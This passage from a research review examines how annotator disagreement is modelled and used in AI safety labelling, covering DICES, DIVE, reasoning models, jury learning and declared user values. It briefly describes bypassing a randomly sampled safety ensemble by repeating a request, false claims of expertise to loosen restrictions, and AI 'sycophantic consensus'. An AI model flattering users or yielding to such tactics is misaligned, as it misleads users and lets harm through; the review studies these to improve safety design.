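The number of annotators also affects training. Kohli trained models on labels from random subsets of the 100 annotators and calculated how much of the benefit of the full panel each subset kept, compared with training on majority labels. A second experiment did the same for conversations from DICES, with a full panel of 58:

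| Annotators per item | Sentence pairs: matching the distribution | Sentence pairs: identifying divisive items | DICES: matching the distribution | DICES: identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three annotators are usually enough to estimate roughly how popular the leading label is, and the match to the distribution depends mostly on that. Learning which items are more divisive than others takes more annotators. The validation labels always came from the full panel, so a project with only three annotators per item, including for validation, would probably keep somewhat less of the benefit.

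### Calibration of value-profile decoders

Sorensen and colleagues trained decoders that predict a person's rating from a text about the person's values, and these decoders were well calibrated. Calibration lets a user treat a decoder's confidence as a guide to its error rate. It also matters because people with the same values still give different ratings, and a good decoder should reproduce that spread. To protect calibration, the team trained for only one pass through the data and stored part of the model in a more precise number format, because the original format rounded high probabilities too coarsely.

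They then used the decoders to predict how much annotators would agree on each item. For each one they took 100 value profiles, none inferred from ratings of that item, and calculated the chance that two of these simulated people would give the same answer. The profiles came from the dataset's own raters, which settled how to weight them, at least for that dataset.

Predicted agreement correlated with observed agreement on all three datasets, and significantly on two (hate speech and moral judgements). But it explained less than 20% of the variance (R² < 0.2).

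Much of the shortfall could be noise, because the items had only about five raters each. In Kohli's data on sentence pairs, the disagreement among three randomly chosen annotators had a correlation of 0.44 with the disagreement among all 100, so even the full panel's disagreement would explain only about 19% of the variance in the disagreement among three. With ten annotators the correlation was 0.74, or 55% of the variance. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an R² just under 0.2 with five raters is better than it sounds.

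### Separating disagreement from lack of data

Two flags out of five and 40 flags out of 100 both give a share of 0.4. The first result could easily come from a true rate of 0.2 or 0.6, and asking more people would narrow the range. The second leaves little doubt that people disagree. Researchers call uncertainty about the true rate epistemic, because it comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. They call the uncertainty due to disagreement itself aleatoric, because it remains however much data there is.

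*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* proposes a model that estimates value disagreement and data uncertainty separately. One part learns the population's average preference, another learns how widely preferences are spread, and their training signals follow separate paths. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains why this kind of separation helps. If a model derives both estimates from the same predicted probabilities, the estimates are mathematically linked, so an item that lacks data can look like one that people disagree about.

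On artificial data with known answers, the new model ranked items by lack of data substantially better than the baseline did, and still recovered the level of disagreement. On disputed pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, its two estimates were much less correlated than the baseline's. This is weaker evidence, because uncorrelated estimates can both be wrong. The model suggests a rule for deciding whether to add annotators for each item or preserve the disagreement. A preliminary simulation with held-out annotators favoured the rule.

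*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model that has had more testing on real labels. The variance between its five slightly different predictors is taken as a sign of what the model hasn't learned, and a separate output is trained to predict annotator disagreement. The paper gives the example of a review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might be unsure because it has rarely seen "I suppose", or because competent readers would disagree about whether this is praise.

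On HateXplain, a dataset of toxic posts, the variance from the smallest version of the new model had a correlation of 0.23 with its errors, and its ambiguity output had a correlation of 0.41 with annotator disagreement. An ordinary ensemble of five models had correlations of 0.20 and 0.27, though it was slightly more accurate (74.5% against 72.1%). On a dataset of emotions, the new model's correlations were 0.09 and 0.18. Its best result was 0.74 for disagreement in restaurant reviews, but this may have been easier to achieve because the researchers measured disagreement by how often annotators answered "unknown". People may also give that answer when a review doesn't mention the noise or the food.

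Neither model can identify why people disagree, and adding more annotators doesn't help. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule for choosing how to handle each split did little better than guessing, even with 512 anonymous votes per item. It became reliable only when the researchers added repeated votes from the same people and a "no preference" option.

### Whether reasoning helps

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers could in principle consider how different people would see an item. Ni and colleagues tested whether this improves predictions of disagreement. They compared three settings:

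- models trained with human feedback (RLHF) that answer directly;
- the same models with a prompt to reason step by step first;
- models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which reason at length as a result of reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

The researchers tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, giving them either five examples or none. The models either stated the share of annotators who would choose a label or gave their best guess ten times, in which case the frequency of each answer served as the prediction. The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot responses, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. From each dataset, the researchers took 1,000 random items and 200 on which at least a third of the annotators had disagreed with the majority.

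Asking for the share gave a more accurate distribution than repeated guessing in 98.3% of matched comparisons on divisive items and 92.5% on random ones. Repeated guessing was usually better at predicting the majority label, another sign that the targets differ.

The next table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual shares on divisive items, for models that stated a share and had no examples. The last column is for ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on human labels.

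| Dataset | RLHF, direct answer | RLHF, step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 series | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotions | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotions | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the RLHF models on every dataset. The R1 models did worse than the RLHF models that reasoned step by step on every dataset, though mostly better than the models that answered directly. Across 50 matched comparisons, including some with examples in the prompt, the R1 models beat the RLHF models on divisive items only 18% of the time. On random items the results were mixed, and forcing the R1 models to reason longer made little difference.

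Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a single right answer makes a model worse at representing several defensible ones. They read the reasoning for 40 items on which the largest R1 model and its RLHF counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the R1 model concentrated on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model considered people's different backgrounds. However, the four smaller R1 models learned by imitating the largest one's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

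The test on divisive items is also flawed, because a low error may show only that a model tends to answer near the middle. The minority share on these items is always between a third and a half, so a model that always answered 0.5 would be off by at most 0.167, which is less than the average error of any language model in the table. ModernBERT had by far the lowest error on divisive chatbot preferences, but on random items from the same dataset, its predicted disagreement had a correlation of just 0.003 with the annotators' actual disagreement.

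Ni and colleagues mention a study by Yoon and colleagues which found that this type of reasoning improves models' calibration about their own answers. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns a model's confidence in its answers and the other concerns its predictions about a population. A developer who chose a reasoning model for its well-calibrated confidence could still get poor estimates of how people would vote.

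The R1 models date from early 2025, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since. The available newer tests are smaller, but their results are similar. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) had a reasoning model write several candidate distributions for each item in the LeWiDi-2025 datasets and tried to pick the best one. This method works well in mathematics but did not yet work for disagreement. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, tested four language models on 1,139 factual claims that different authorities dispute. None reliably acknowledged the dispute, and turning on their reasoning mode did more harm than good.

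## How minority views are lost under each approach

In this section, "minority" means the people whose judgement of an item differs from the most common one, whether or not they share a demographic trait. A model can match its training labels perfectly and still leave out the views of people who supplied none. Views can also be lost when a later step discards people's labels, or when the operator's policy doesn't mention a value they hold.

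### From recruitment to output

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of whom belong to a small religion, and a cartoon mocks one of its rituals. Sixty of the members find the cartoon harmful, as do 45 of the other 900 users, so the true flag rate is 10.5%. A developer who trains on people's labels can lose these objections in four ways:

| Step | Result for the cartoon | Whose view disappears |
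|---|---|---|
| Recruit a panel in which only 2% belong to the religion | Flag rate of 6.1% | Most of the members' |
| Keep only the majority label | "Safe" | Everyone who objects |
| Keep one majority label for members and one for non-members | "Harmful" for members, "safe" for the rest | The 40 members who don't object and the 45 outsiders who do |
| Train a model to give the most common answer | "Safe" every time | Everyone who objects, even if the earlier steps kept their labels |

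Recruitment can leave gaps even in studies that aim for diversity. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Eighteen of their 1,095 participants chose they/them pronouns. Each participant rated five responses, so at most 90 of the 1,761 responses (5%) had a rating from any of these 18. Outsiders usually can't check commercial models for such gaps. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

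Averaging within a demographic group assumes its members mostly agree. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images. The team recruited evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, all raters together scored 0.24. The most cohesive combination of age and ethnicity, Black Gen Z raters, scored only 0.33. Some categories also combine quite different people. The "East Asian" group, for example, includes raters whom the recruitment site lists as Middle Eastern.

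The last loss can happen during training, as when RLHF turns a 60/40 preference into a 98% tendency, or when a developer prunes outlying reward functions. It can also happen afterwards. At a temperature of 0, which Ali and colleagues used in their tests, a language model always picks the most likely next token, so a model that had learned to favour one opening over another by 60 to 40 would use the first every time.

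### Five ways of handling disagreement

Ali and colleagues recruited people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well a response recognises and considers the user's emotions). This produced 27,375 ratings, but only 5,475 for each quality, or about three per response. A language model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions such as to answer like someone who believes in patriarchy. For about 85% of the responses, the raters didn't all choose the same point on the five-point scale.

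Some groups' ratings differed on average. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. These percentages are differences in odds, not in scores.

The researchers then trained seven fairly small language models on different groups' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings for the groups they compared. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better- and worse-rated responses without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The choice of annotators changed the models slightly. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Emotional awareness scores were about 0.05 higher after training on liberal rather than conservative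 participants' ratings, and on White rather than Black participants' ratings.

In another experiment, the team used everyone's toxicity ratings but handled disagreement in five ways. The middle column is an estimate from the study's published counts:

| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
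| Keep the majority label, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's label | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues equalised the size of the training sets when comparing groups, but they don't report doing so for these five sets. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as majority voting and about 20 times as many as unanimous agreement, so some of the benefit could come from having more data.

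Dataset size can't easily explain why averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, since averaging also leaves one label per response. Ties probably hurt majority voting. With about three raters and five possible ratings, the raters will often all choose different ratings, and the method then picks one of them at random. This would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater.

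Averaging also hides dissent. If three people rate a response's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the rounded average is 2. Nobody chose that rating, and it doesn't show that one person found the response highly toxic. A developer can therefore use a method that erases the minority's judgement and still get nearly all of the reduction in toxicity.

### Why lower toxicity does not show representation

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. Their experiment shows that some ways of combining labels lead to lower toxicity scores, but it doesn't measure whether the models reflect minority views. A developer who trained only on the strictest rater's labels might get an even lower score while ignoring everyone else. If a minority finds blunt language acceptable, a model that learned from them might get a higher toxicity score because it reflected their view.

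The results for emotional awareness show why relying on a single judge is a problem. Black participants tended to give higher ratings for this quality, yet GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on their ratings lower than models trained on White participants' ratings, possibly because the two groups have different standards of empathy and GPT-4o-mini's is closer to the White participants'. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on 50 responses, but that is little evidence of whether it agrees equally well with each group.

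A better test would be to show the new responses to members of each group. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse a shared model serves a minority than a model trained for that minority would. If members of a group approve of 80% of the responses from a model trained for them and 55% of those from the shared model, their regret is 25 percentage points. This gap could stay the same or grow even if toxicity fell for everyone.

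### What majority voting hides in DICES

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* looks for suppressed views directly, using the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES. Its annotator policy models are short sets of rules that imitate how a person or group labels conversations. A language model first records which concepts appear in each conversation, such as "model: changing the subject". The annotator policy model then treats the conversation as safe unless it contains every concept in at least one rule.

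The researchers trained one such model for each demographic group, on that group's majority label, and another on the majority label of all raters. They then looked for rules that appeared in a group's model but not in the overall one. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. These rules explained fewer of the disagreements for women, White raters, Gen Z raters and people with degrees, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had the most influence on the overall vote.

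In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replies warmly, talking about the wonders of nature and asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The millennials' model had a rule that combined a false claim presented as fact, a kind reply and a change of subject.

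Some differences of this kind will be due to chance. If everyone has a 45% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a group of 25 people will produce an "unsafe" majority about 31% of the time. Each group's label is also a majority vote, so the method can show what most millennials think while hiding the views of those who disagree.

The rules can only make a verdict stricter. If a group accepts something that the majority flags, its annotator policy model cannot represent that view. The paper suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that it also flags what those groups consider harmful. This would not help a minority that finds the majority too strict.

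### Values that nobody wrote down

Conditioning a model on a declared value avoids majority voting, but it only helps people whose values someone has put into words. Some DICES raters thought that a chatbot that changes the subject after an offensive remark has silently accepted it. Others objected when the chatbot asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The safety experts who wrote the reference labels considered both kinds of reply safe, but the instructions didn't settle whether either was. A safety model given the same instructions would have to rely on its training, where the majority's view or the developer's is likely to prevail.

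Clearer instructions would have to side with one view or the other. The same is true of another example from the study, a principle that asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

Some harms are particularly easy to leave out of a policy. The DIVE prompts include "Mexican men" and "a group of typical scientists", which contain nothing offensive, but the resulting images may imply something harmful about who Mexicans or scientists are. Rules against slurs, violence or nudity would not cover this.

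### One policy for everyone

DIVE also shows that when everyone is subject to the same policy, images in the "bias" category can pass more often than sexually explicit or violent ones. Five raters trained in safety guidelines had already judged each image. Rastogi and colleagues compared these raters' majority verdict with the verdicts of two automatic safety models, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and with the ratings of their own diverse panel. The trained raters classified 24% of the images as unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%. All three passed 307 of the 450 "bias" images (68%), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones.

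The panel often saw harm in bias images that the trained raters and both models had judged safe. The trained raters and LlavaGuard missed less of what the panel considered harmful when the images were explicit or violent. ShieldGemma missed less only when they were explicit.

The panel also had its own minorities. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the group would probably flag and the others would pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, the bias category had 24 to 28 such images, or about 6%. An evaluation with five randomly chosen raters per image could easily miss these objections. Differences between individuals from different groups were modest. A Black rater gave an image a higher harm score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

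Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided opinion, so these figures don't show how often safety systems miss harm in ordinary images. By their published counts, a majority of the trained raters had called about 53% of the images in the original collection unsafe, compared with 24% of those in DIVE. For 366 of DIVE's 1,000 images, the submitter had called the image unsafe and all five trained raters had called it safe. The trained raters' high miss rate is therefore partly a result of how the images were chosen.

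The trained raters and the panel also answered different questions. The raters applied guidelines, while the panelists said how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. A rater who passed a stereotyped image may have applied the policy correctly. In that case the panel's view was lost when someone wrote the policy, and more accurate enforcement wouldn't restore it. The raters' backgrounds may matter too, but the dataset doesn't record them.

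### Asking a model to judge as a group would

An operator could try to fill the gaps in a policy by telling a model to take a particular group's perspective. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Gemma. Without demographic information, the model's harm scores had a rank correlation of about 0.02 with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. With a description of the group, the correlation rose to about 0.23, and adding example ratings didn't improve it.

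Even this gain may have little to do with demographics. The published prompt that describes the group also defines the scale, with 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe. The prompt without demographics gives the range from 0 to 4 but doesn't define either end. The model may have done better only because the scale was defined. Larger models might do the task better, but the link between demographics and individual judgements would still be weak.

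In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) tested whether a demographic description changes a model's safety judgements. They gave three language models prompts based on DICES, each with a profile such as a female college student from a city, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's average score was 0.36 for profiles aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 for those over 40. It was 0.39 for profiles of women and 0.41 for profiles of men, although women saw more harm than men in both DIVE and Ali and colleagues' study.

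This mismatch is hard to interpret, partly because the materials differed. The instruction also asks the model to judge a query "under the given demographic context", which could describe the person asking the question or the person judging it. More importantly, the study collected no new human ratings and didn't compare the models' verdicts with the existing human ratings in DICES. It shows that a profile can shift a model's verdict, but not whether the verdict matches the views of any real group.

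Naseem and colleagues treat low sensitivity to demographics as a strength, and GPT-4o did best on this measure. That makes sense if the aim is to apply one rule equally to everybody, but a model meant to represent different groups should vary its judgements about as much as the groups' own judgements vary. A model that ignored the profile would get a perfect sensitivity score of 0, even though it would represent the same default view each time and could leave out minority views.

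### Variation as an end in itself

So far, the case for keeping minority labels has depended partly on their usefulness, for example in reducing toxicity or finding harms that others miss. Xu and colleagues argue that usefulness isn't enough. They say researchers first treated disagreement as noise and later as a signal that could improve a model, and they want dataset makers to treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*).

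They argue that much disagreement is legitimate and reflects the diversity of human values. Language models now influence what people believe and decide, and their effects on society can become visible only at large scale. A model trained on data that contain an artificial consensus may spread that consensus to everyone who uses it. They conclude that developers should preserve people's differences from the start, whether or not this raises a benchmark score.

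The two justifications lead to different decisions. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, averaging reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. A developer who valued disagreement only as a signal could reasonably average the labels to save effort. Xu and colleagues would still want the developer to keep and publish the separate ratings.

A system can preserve a view without acting on it. When judges disagree, a court issues one binding ruling by majority vote, and the minority can publish a dissent. Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI system could similarly give a single answer while recording the views it didn't follow. A developer reconsidering the decision later would then know the objections.

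The phrase "end in itself" is harder to defend if it applies to every difference between labels. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 100 people judged whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence saying that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said it was undetermined, and one said the sentences contradicted each other. They disagreed about how electronics relates to technology, and nobody's way of life depends on the answer. A developer could also create more variation by writing vague instructions, but that would hardly improve the dataset.

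Xu and colleagues can answer that they want to preserve only legitimate variation. But developers would then need to separate it from error, and Xu and colleagues concede that this remains difficult. Their argument is also more convincing if the goal is for people's considered views to count, and variation is valuable because it records them.

### When the minority label is a mistake

The simplest reply to Xu and colleagues is that many minority labels are errors. Their evidence doesn't show how many. They cite Zhang and colleagues' analysis of preference data to claim that annotation error explains less than a quarter of disagreements, but that figure seems to come from the category for errors in the chatbots' responses, not from a count of annotators' mistakes.

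When five raters label each item, majority voting discards any objection made by only one or two of them. This filters out errors, but it also removes sincere minority views, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone agrees that 90% of items are safe, but each rater clicks the wrong label on these items 2% of the time. On the other 10% of items, a fifth of people sincerely object. About two thirds of lone objections would then be slips, but when two of the five raters object, the objections would be sincere more than 85% of the time.

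A developer could instead check whether the same person objects repeatedly to similar items, since random slips would rarely form a pattern. Annotator policy models make this check possible, but consistent objections can also come from misunderstanding the task. DICES raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some consistently labelled conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was safe.

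A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether raters misunderstood the task in this way or hold a strict view about what chatbots should tolerate. Reminding the raters of the instruction and asking again might show which it is, because a rater who misread the task should change the label and one who thinks the reply was too accommodating should keep it. This takes more work than a vote, but the developer could limit it to items where the objections form a pattern.

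### When the view is one a safety system should reject

Some minority labels are sincere but still a poor basis for a safety system. Suppose 5% of annotators consider a threat against a politician acceptable. A chatbot that expressed each opinion as often as annotators held it would endorse the threat in one conversation out of 20. A record that some people hold this view could be useful to researchers, but that is no reason for the chatbot to express it.

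The problem extends beyond permissive views. Being cautious on behalf of every group is not neutral, because one group's rule can censor another group. For example, a group might consider any friendly mention of a gay couple unsafe. If a developer added every group's "unsafe" rules to the majority's model, the model would block these mentions, even though the rules were added to protect minorities.

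A safety system has to reject some views, but this doesn't justify discarding a view because few people hold it. A majority vote would discard a small religion's objection to a cartoon as readily as a minority's approval of threats, and if 60% of annotators approved of threats, it would adopt their view. To keep the objection and reject the approval of threats, a developer has to judge what each view would permit or forbid and who would bear the consequences. A written policy can at least make that judgement public, so that the people it overrules can find the rule and object to it.

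## From predicted judgements to a decision

Under both approaches, the developer still has to choose a rule for turning predictions into decisions. A service can't decide whether to show a joke from a predicted flag rate of 0.34 alone. It also can't decide from a prediction that a sensitive user would flag the joke with probability 0.9 until someone decides whether that user's values should count.

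### Four rules for one joke

Suppose a service has 1,000 users with the same mix of values as the annotators, so 700 tolerate crude language and 300 are sensitive to it. 70 of the tolerant users and 270 of the sensitive ones would flag the joke. The service can err by showing the joke to people who would flag it or by hiding it from people who would accept it.

| Rule | What happens to the joke | See a joke they would flag | Miss a joke they would accept |
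|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Shown to everyone | 340 | 0 |
| Block if the flag rate exceeds 0.5 | Shown to everyone | 340 | 0 |
| Block if the flag rate exceeds 0.3 | Hidden from everyone | 0 | 660 |
| Apply each user's declared value | Shown to 700, hidden from 300 | 70 | 30 |
| Apply an operator's policy against crude language | Hidden from everyone | 0 | 660 |
| Apply an operator's policy that permits it | Shown to everyone | 340 | 0 |

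For a yes-or-no label, following the majority is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. Most of the errors under that rule affect sensitive users, nine in ten of whom see a joke they object to. A threshold of 0.3 shifts the errors to tolerant users, who make up 630 of the 660 people who miss a joke they would have accepted.

The threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let a be the harm when someone sees a joke they would flag, and b the loss when someone misses a joke they would accept. At a flag rate of p, blocking does less damage on average when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which means when

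p > b / (a + b)

A threshold of 0.5 is right if an unwanted joke and a missing one are equally bad, and 0.3 is right if the unwanted joke is about 2.3 times as bad. The developer has to choose this ratio because it can't be inferred from the annotators' labels.

The threshold also determines how large a minority must be before its objections count. If a share s of users is sensitive, the flag rate is 0.1 + 0.8s, which passes 0.3 once a quarter of users are sensitive but passes 0.5 only when more than half are. If the flag rate comes from only five annotators, a threshold of 0.3 blocks anything with two or more flags, and the joke would get that many about 55% of the time.

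Applying declared values produces by far the fewest errors, at 100. But this assumes that all 1,000 users have declared a value and described themselves accurately, and that the joke affects only the person who reads it. Under an operator's policy, the outcome depends on what the operator wrote. If the policy permits crude language, 340 people see something they would flag even though the safety model made no mistake.

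### Three ways to deploy an ensemble

An ensemble of reward functions leaves the same choice open. Halpern and colleagues point out that a calibrated ensemble doesn't settle how to use the language models trained on it, and they describe three options:

- Query every model, then show the user all the answers or combine them into one consensus statement. They suggest this for advice, brainstorming and debates about policy.
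- Select the one model that best matches a preference the user has declared. Their examples include personal assistants and safety policies for particular groups.
- Pick a model at random, in proportion to its weight. They recommend this for creative work such as stories and images, where always returning the favourite answer makes the output repetitive.

All three can work for reward models, because a chatbot can give different answers to different people. But selection is difficult in practice. The ensemble comes from anonymous votes, so its reward functions have no descriptions, and someone has to work out what each one rewards before matching it to a user. Some may not correspond to any real group's views.

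A safety model that must give one verdict can't both show a post and block it, so the nearest thing to a consensus is to add up the weight of the rewards that would block the post and compare the total with a threshold. This takes an extra step, because rewards trained on pairs rank one response above another without showing whether either is acceptable. A developer could solve this by comparing each response with a refusal.

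Random selection works badly for safety decisions. Two people who post the same joke could get different verdicts for no reason anyone could explain. People could also exploit it by repeating a request. If rewards with 90% of the weight would block a dangerous request, and the system draws a new reward each time, someone who makes the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Selecting by declared preference is reasonable when the verdict affects only what that user sees, but much less so when other people could be harmed.

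### Jury learning

Before any of this work on ensembles, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers openly choose whose judgement a model follows. It argued that a label distribution shows how many people disagree, but a developer who has to make a decision also needs to know who disagrees and why. For a comment about transgender people, for example, a developer may want to give more weight to LGBTQ+ annotators.

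The developer fills the seats of an imaginary jury, usually 12, by specifying traits such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system then reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment.
2. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
3. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, to get 100 juries of the same composition.
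4. The median of the juries' averages decides the verdict.

Taking the median limits the damage if the model is badly wrong about a few annotators. The system also reports how many of the juries would have ruled the other way.

Gordon and colleagues trained the jury model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so modelling individuals accounted for much of the gain. The standard model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which the jury model reduced to 0.65.

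The team then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's mix of annotators, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average they reversed 13.6% of the standard model's verdicts, and the comments with reversed verdicts were more divisive than the others. The 13.6% figure doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different people, because the comparison was between two different models. Some verdicts would probably have changed even with a jury that copied the dataset's original mix.

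The composition of a "conditional jury" changes with the topic. For instance, six seats might stay the same while the other six go to women when a post is about the #MeToo movement. A "counterfactual jury" is the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. Suppose a developer could fill seats by value, and gave eight to tolerant people and four to sensitive ones. The expected number of flags for the joke would be 8 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.4 out of 12. To get more than six, the developer would have to move three seats from tolerant people to sensitive ones.

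The dataset doesn't record tolerance of crude language, however, so the moderators could choose jurors only by gender, race and politics. Demographics predict individual judgements only weakly, so a jury that looks diverse could still consist mostly of people who tolerate crude language. The moderators could at least see this, because the system predicts each juror's rating separately.

Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer can leave out the people a comment targets, and that a jury of racists will produce a racist classifier. Companies might also point to the jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. Choosing jurors by sexual orientation puts annotators' privacy at risk, since it requires a record that could leak. The researchers recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders test alternatives, so that people can challenge the choice of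 jurors as they can in an American court.

### Using distributions and declared values together

A developer can use both approaches, since predicted distributions are good for finding disputes and declared values are one way to settle them. A content filter might work like this:

1. Block anything that breaks a fixed rule, such as a rule against threats, whatever the user has declared.
2. Predict the label distribution for everything else, both overall and within groups.
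3. If an item is contested, apply the declared value of the person who will see it.
4. If that person hasn't declared a value, or the value doesn't settle the matter, use a default or ask a human moderator.

The joke would reach step 3, where it would be shown to tolerant users and hidden from sensitive ones. If instead every user had a 34% chance of flagging it, knowing a user's declared value would not change the prediction of 0.34, and the joke would go on to step 4.

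The group predictions in step 2 protect small minorities. A filter based only on overall flag rates between 20% and 80% would treat the cartoon that mocked a religious ritual as uncontroversial, although most members of the religion objected to it. A simpler safeguard is to let users hide a category of content no matter how few other people object to it.

Distributions can also expose gaps in a written policy. If a policy allows an image that half of some group would call harmful, as often happened with stereotyped images in DIVE, the people who maintain the policy can review the image and decide whether a rule is missing or the policy is right as it stands.

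This design depends on finding the contested items, and Zhang and colleagues' tests of reward models showed that models still do this imperfectly. A developer should therefore also send people a random sample of the items the model classifies as uncontroversial.

OpenAI already applies declared preferences within fixed limits. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the rules fit together. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, mainly cover catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts, and neither users nor the developers of other services can override them. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else, so a user who wants to be roasted can set aside the default against abuse.

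Some defaults are easier to override than others. A model may adjust its tone to suit the context unprompted, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks, so that the change is clear. The same distinction is useful for value profiles. A system could reasonably infer from someone's past ratings that they like short answers, but it should ask before assuming that they want answers from one political side.

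### Who may declare a value

People have the strongest claim to declare values for themselves on matters that mainly affect them. A user who says they tolerate crude jokes bears the consequences of seeing one. But if the same user says they tolerate threats and asks for help writing one, the recipient bears the consequences, and the user has no authority to accept them on the recipient's behalf.

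The decision is harder in shared spaces. In a group chat of ten people drawn at random from the service's users, there is a 97% chance that at least one is sensitive to crude language. Following the most sensitive member's judgement would hide the joke in nearly every such chat, but a majority rule would usually ignore that member. Hiding the joke only from members who object would help, but they would miss part of the conversation.

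Some people also declare values for others. Parents choose filters for their children, and employers set rules for the tools their staff use. These declarations need their own limits, because they can harm people who didn't choose them. A parent may reasonably block violent videos, but a filter that hides any mention of gay people could cut a gay teenager off from help. OpenAI adds protections for users under 18 on top of its other hard rules.

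A system usually can't check whether a user's declaration is true. This matters most when the declaration would loosen restrictions, because someone who falsely claims to be a security researcher may obtain a working attack. A user who falsely claims to dislike crude language only misses some content they would have liked. A service can therefore accept requests for stricter treatment of a user's own feed fairly freely, but should accept requests for looser treatment only where a lie would do little damage.

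Many small permissions can also add up to harm. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) mentions that internal reviewers considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. A million persuasive political messages tailored to different voters may be harmful even if one message for one consenting user is not. A rule based only on the user's declared value would allow every request for such a message.

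Declaring a value also reduces the user's privacy. A request to hide jokes about a particular religion may reveal the user's own religion, and a full value profile could reveal their politics or sexuality. A service can reduce the risk by asking for narrow preferences, such as "hide crude language", and storing them on the user's device. Narrow preferences may also work better, since the reward models in EVALUESTEER performed much better when given only the relevant preferences than when given a full profile.

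### When following a user's view becomes flattery

A system that follows each user's values may end up telling everyone what they want to hear. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "sycophantic consensus", and it is why they distrust measures of pluralism that average over users.

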